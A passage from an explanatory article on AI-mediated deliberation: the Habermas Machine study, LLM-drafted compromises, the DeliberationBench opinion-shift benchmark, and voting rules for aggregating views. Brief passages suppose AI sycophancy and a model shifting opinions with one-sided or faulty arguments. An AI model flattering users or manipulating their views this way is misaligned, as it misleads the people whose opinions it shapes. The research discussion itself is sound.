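- The group ranks the leading drafts, and each person writes a criticism of the winner.
- The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group ranks those.

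The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, they gave one member some training and offered a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, and their statements were shorter, but people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view.

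Members of each group also moved closer to agreement. The researchers subtracted the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other, so an evenly split group would score 0 and a unanimous one 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the benefit may come from good mediation, whether a human or a machine provides it.

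To test whether a system that seeks approval would ignore minorities, Tessler and colleagues measured how close each statement was to the majority's and minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Members' own opinions still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

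The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK. They found some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinion on Brexit didn't move.

The assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group shared the shopkeeper's mistaken belief about morning deliveries, the machine could write a statement that they all endorsed but that was wrong about the plan. Private mediation also involves no face-to-face discussion, so people may miss the chance to build relationships with opponents. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, makes this a central objection and argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational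 side of democratic participation.

### Drafting a compromise

People can endorse a statement and still disagree about what to do. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a family dinner to explain the difference between consensus and compromise. If one person wants chicken, another beef and another lamb, they have a consensus that they want meat. A compromise might be to eat the chicken already in the fridge tonight and save the beef and lamb for another day.

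The study used 2,400 pairs of views about whether public places felt safe or welcoming. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, listed each side's suggestions and drafted a compromise. A separate model then scored how closely the draft matched the emotional content of each view, and Claude used both scores to revise it. This is a rough stand-in for predicting how each side would react. The draft counts as neutral if the two scores are close:

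$$\text{gap}=|s_A-s_B|.$$

In one example, the first writer values her close-knit neighbourhood, while the second feels unsafe in a park because of drug use in the evenings. One draft proposed lights and security cameras, and another proposed that pairs of volunteers run evening activities in the park. The researchers preferred the volunteer proposal because cameras would do nothing for the community ties that the first writer values.

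Fifty people rated compromises from the viewpoint of one of the two writers. Given five options for each pair, they preferred a draft revised with the scores 77 per cent of the time. Two of the five options were revised this way, which gave the method an extra chance to win, but people still chose each of them (37 and 40 per cent) about twice as often as a draft made with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (18 per cent).

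The raters were only imagining themselves in someone else's position, and none of them had to live with the result. The two writers in the example weren't negotiating, and may not have been describing the same place. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good draft, because a proposal that matches neither view scores as neutral. The equal-approval rule avoids this problem.

A real negotiation also depends on what happens if it fails. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that a successful compromise should leave both sides better off than they would be without one. If the street stays open unless the parties agree, the resident with limited mobility can refuse any plan that keeps her taxi out. If the council will otherwise close the street to all cars, she may have to accept a single permit a week, and her acceptance would show only that she preferred it to having no car access.

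### Does AI change minds the way deliberation does?

DeliberationBench, a benchmark by Hewitt and colleagues, evaluates a model by comparing its effect on people's opinions with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. People may accept this process as a legitimate way to change opinions even if they disagree about which direction opinions should move.

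The researchers had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The 65 policy proposals they discussed came from four earlier polls on US political issues and how chatbots should behave. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead of policy, to test whether chatting with an AI was enough by itself to change opinions.

After conversations averaging ten minutes, about 44 per cent of people who discussed the policies said their views had changed. On both sets of questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The researchers found no such pattern among people who talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although people found GPT-5 less enjoyable and convincing than the others.

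But the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the gap barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). Individual opinions became slightly more spread out, though the difference from the travel group wasn't statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be responsible but didn't test this. Another possibility is that people soften towards opponents partly because they have met them.

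Shifting people's opinions in the same direction as a poll is also limited evidence that a model's influence is good. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They advise against training models to match the polls, but would treat a weak or negative match as a warning sign. Another random sample might also have shifted differently, and experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials.

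Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to screen new models with simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation finds something unusual, which would save a lot of money. But simulated people often exaggerate or flatten real opinions, so a simulation could miss the groups that a model influences most.

### Who decides what the common good is?

Any system that combines people's views needs a rule for doing so, and the rule can determine the result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, describes two rules that an earlier version of the system tried. One counts everyone's preferences equally, and the other considers only the person who likes the proposal least. Suppose three residents rate two plans from 0 to 10:

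| Plan | Café owner | Parent upstairs | Resident with limited mobility | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to all cars | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Let in taxis with permits | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 6 |

Adding up the ratings favours closing the street to all cars, while choosing the option whose lowest rating is highest favours the permits. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so the full closure would win by two votes to one. With rankings, nobody can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but rankings also don't show that the resident has far more at stake. Understanding all three people perfectly would not tell a model which rule to use.

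A model's predictions can also be unfair, even if every vote counts equally. The essay warns that a system may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, so it would more often cast their votes for a plan they don't prefer.

Companies have tried asking the public how AI should behave. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways of doing this. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the results and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. The paper encourages other kinds of participation, perhaps organised outside the technology industry. This makes sense because a company that chooses the questions and the voting rule has made important decisions before the public says anything.

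Agreement is some evidence that a plan serves the common good if everyone it affects agrees, understands the plan, and is free to refuse. Otherwise, agreement may show very little. For example, all three residents might agree to send the traffic down the next street, where nobody has been consulted. Future residents can't take part at all. Tessler and colleagues make a more modest claim about agreement, since people may endorse a statement because it describes their remaining disagreement fairly.

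Researchers can also look at how people's reasons relate to their choices. For the Deliberative Reason Index, people rate considerations and rank policies before and after a discussion. If the discussion helped, people with similar reasons should rank the policies more similarly than before, even if the group as a whole still disagrees. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses this survey on AI agents that deliberate with each other.

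People can settle hard trade-offs when they have enough time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States redesigned the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The new formula weighs ten factors and won wide praise, but the process took twenty years. A model could speed up the drafting for the council, which would leave the residents more time to argue about the rule. They should choose the rule before they see any drafts, while nobody knows which plan it will favour.
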